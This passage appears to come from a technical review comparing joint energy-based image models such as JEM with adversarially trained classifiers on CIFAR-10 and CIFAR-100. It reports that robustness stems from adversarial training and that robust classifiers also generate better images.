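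Adding the generative objective greatly improved the generated images but left robust accuracy about the same or slightly lower. Clean accuracy fell, by as much as 6.6 points on CIFAR-100. The robustness therefore comes from adversarial training with labels. JEM, which has a generative objective but no adversarial training, reaches only 40.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in Yin and colleagues' comparison, and 26.37% in Chen and colleagues' tests with the same budget.

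The joint model is also not a full density estimator. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their more stable loss teaches it where real pictures lie, but not how probable each one is. The benefit here is mainly that robustness improves generation. Even without a generative objective, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier produced better pictures than JEM, with an FID of 28.41 compared with 38.4.
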